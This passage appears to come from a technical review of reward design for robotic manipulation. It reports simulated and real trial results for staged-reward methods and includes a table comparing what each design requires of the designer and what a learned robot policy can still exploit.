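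In 500 simulated trials, the single robot succeeded 93.6% of the time and took 10.8 seconds on average. A method that trained a separate policy for each stage succeeded 91.2% of the time and took 13.3 seconds. Its robots stretched the arm out sideways while carrying the box, apparently because the lifting policy had not been trained on carrying. Another version, which trained a single policy but replaced the rewards of completed stages with their maximum values, never completed the task. On real hardware, the single robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials.

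The strict order applies only in training. After training, the robots run a second policy that learned to imitate the first without being told the stage. If the box falls far from the target, this policy can start over, which the original stage diagram did not always allow.

A designer could go further and soften the gate itself. Replacing the grasp indicator g with 0.2 + 0.8g in PickCube's term for closeness to the target would leave the reward for carrying unchanged but give a pushing robot some reward for moving the cube closer. With the gripper 4 cm from the cube's centre, the pushing robot's reward would rise from 0.91 to 0.97 as the cube moved from 10 cm to 3 cm from the target, instead of staying at 0.80. The robot would then be more likely to discover the push, and the success override would still give the full reward for a successful one.

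### What the designer has to know

None of these studies compares two of the designs on the same manipulation task. The designs differ most clearly in what the designer must know before training and in what the robot can still exploit.

| Design | What the designer must know | What remains exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward machine | Every acceptable route, with a reliable test for each event | Actions between events, such as a short lift at the edge of the circle |
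| Machine built by a planner | Every useful step, with its preconditions and effects | Faulty event tests, and unwanted plans that the listed steps allow |
| Machine built from demonstrations | Which features to detect, with examples of each route | Jumps between states, if the machine has no memory |
| Temporal-logic formula | Which orders matter, and how to scale the margins | Anything the formula leaves out, such as the position of the bread |
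| Condition on the motion | Why the stage matters, and a safe threshold | Routes that meet the condition but cause some other harm |
| Changed task | Which target or obstacle makes the stage necessary | Low rims, generous tolerances and errors in simulated physics |
| Changing stage weights | The stages, their order and limits for each weight | Small rewards for later stages, and any weakness in the stage tests |
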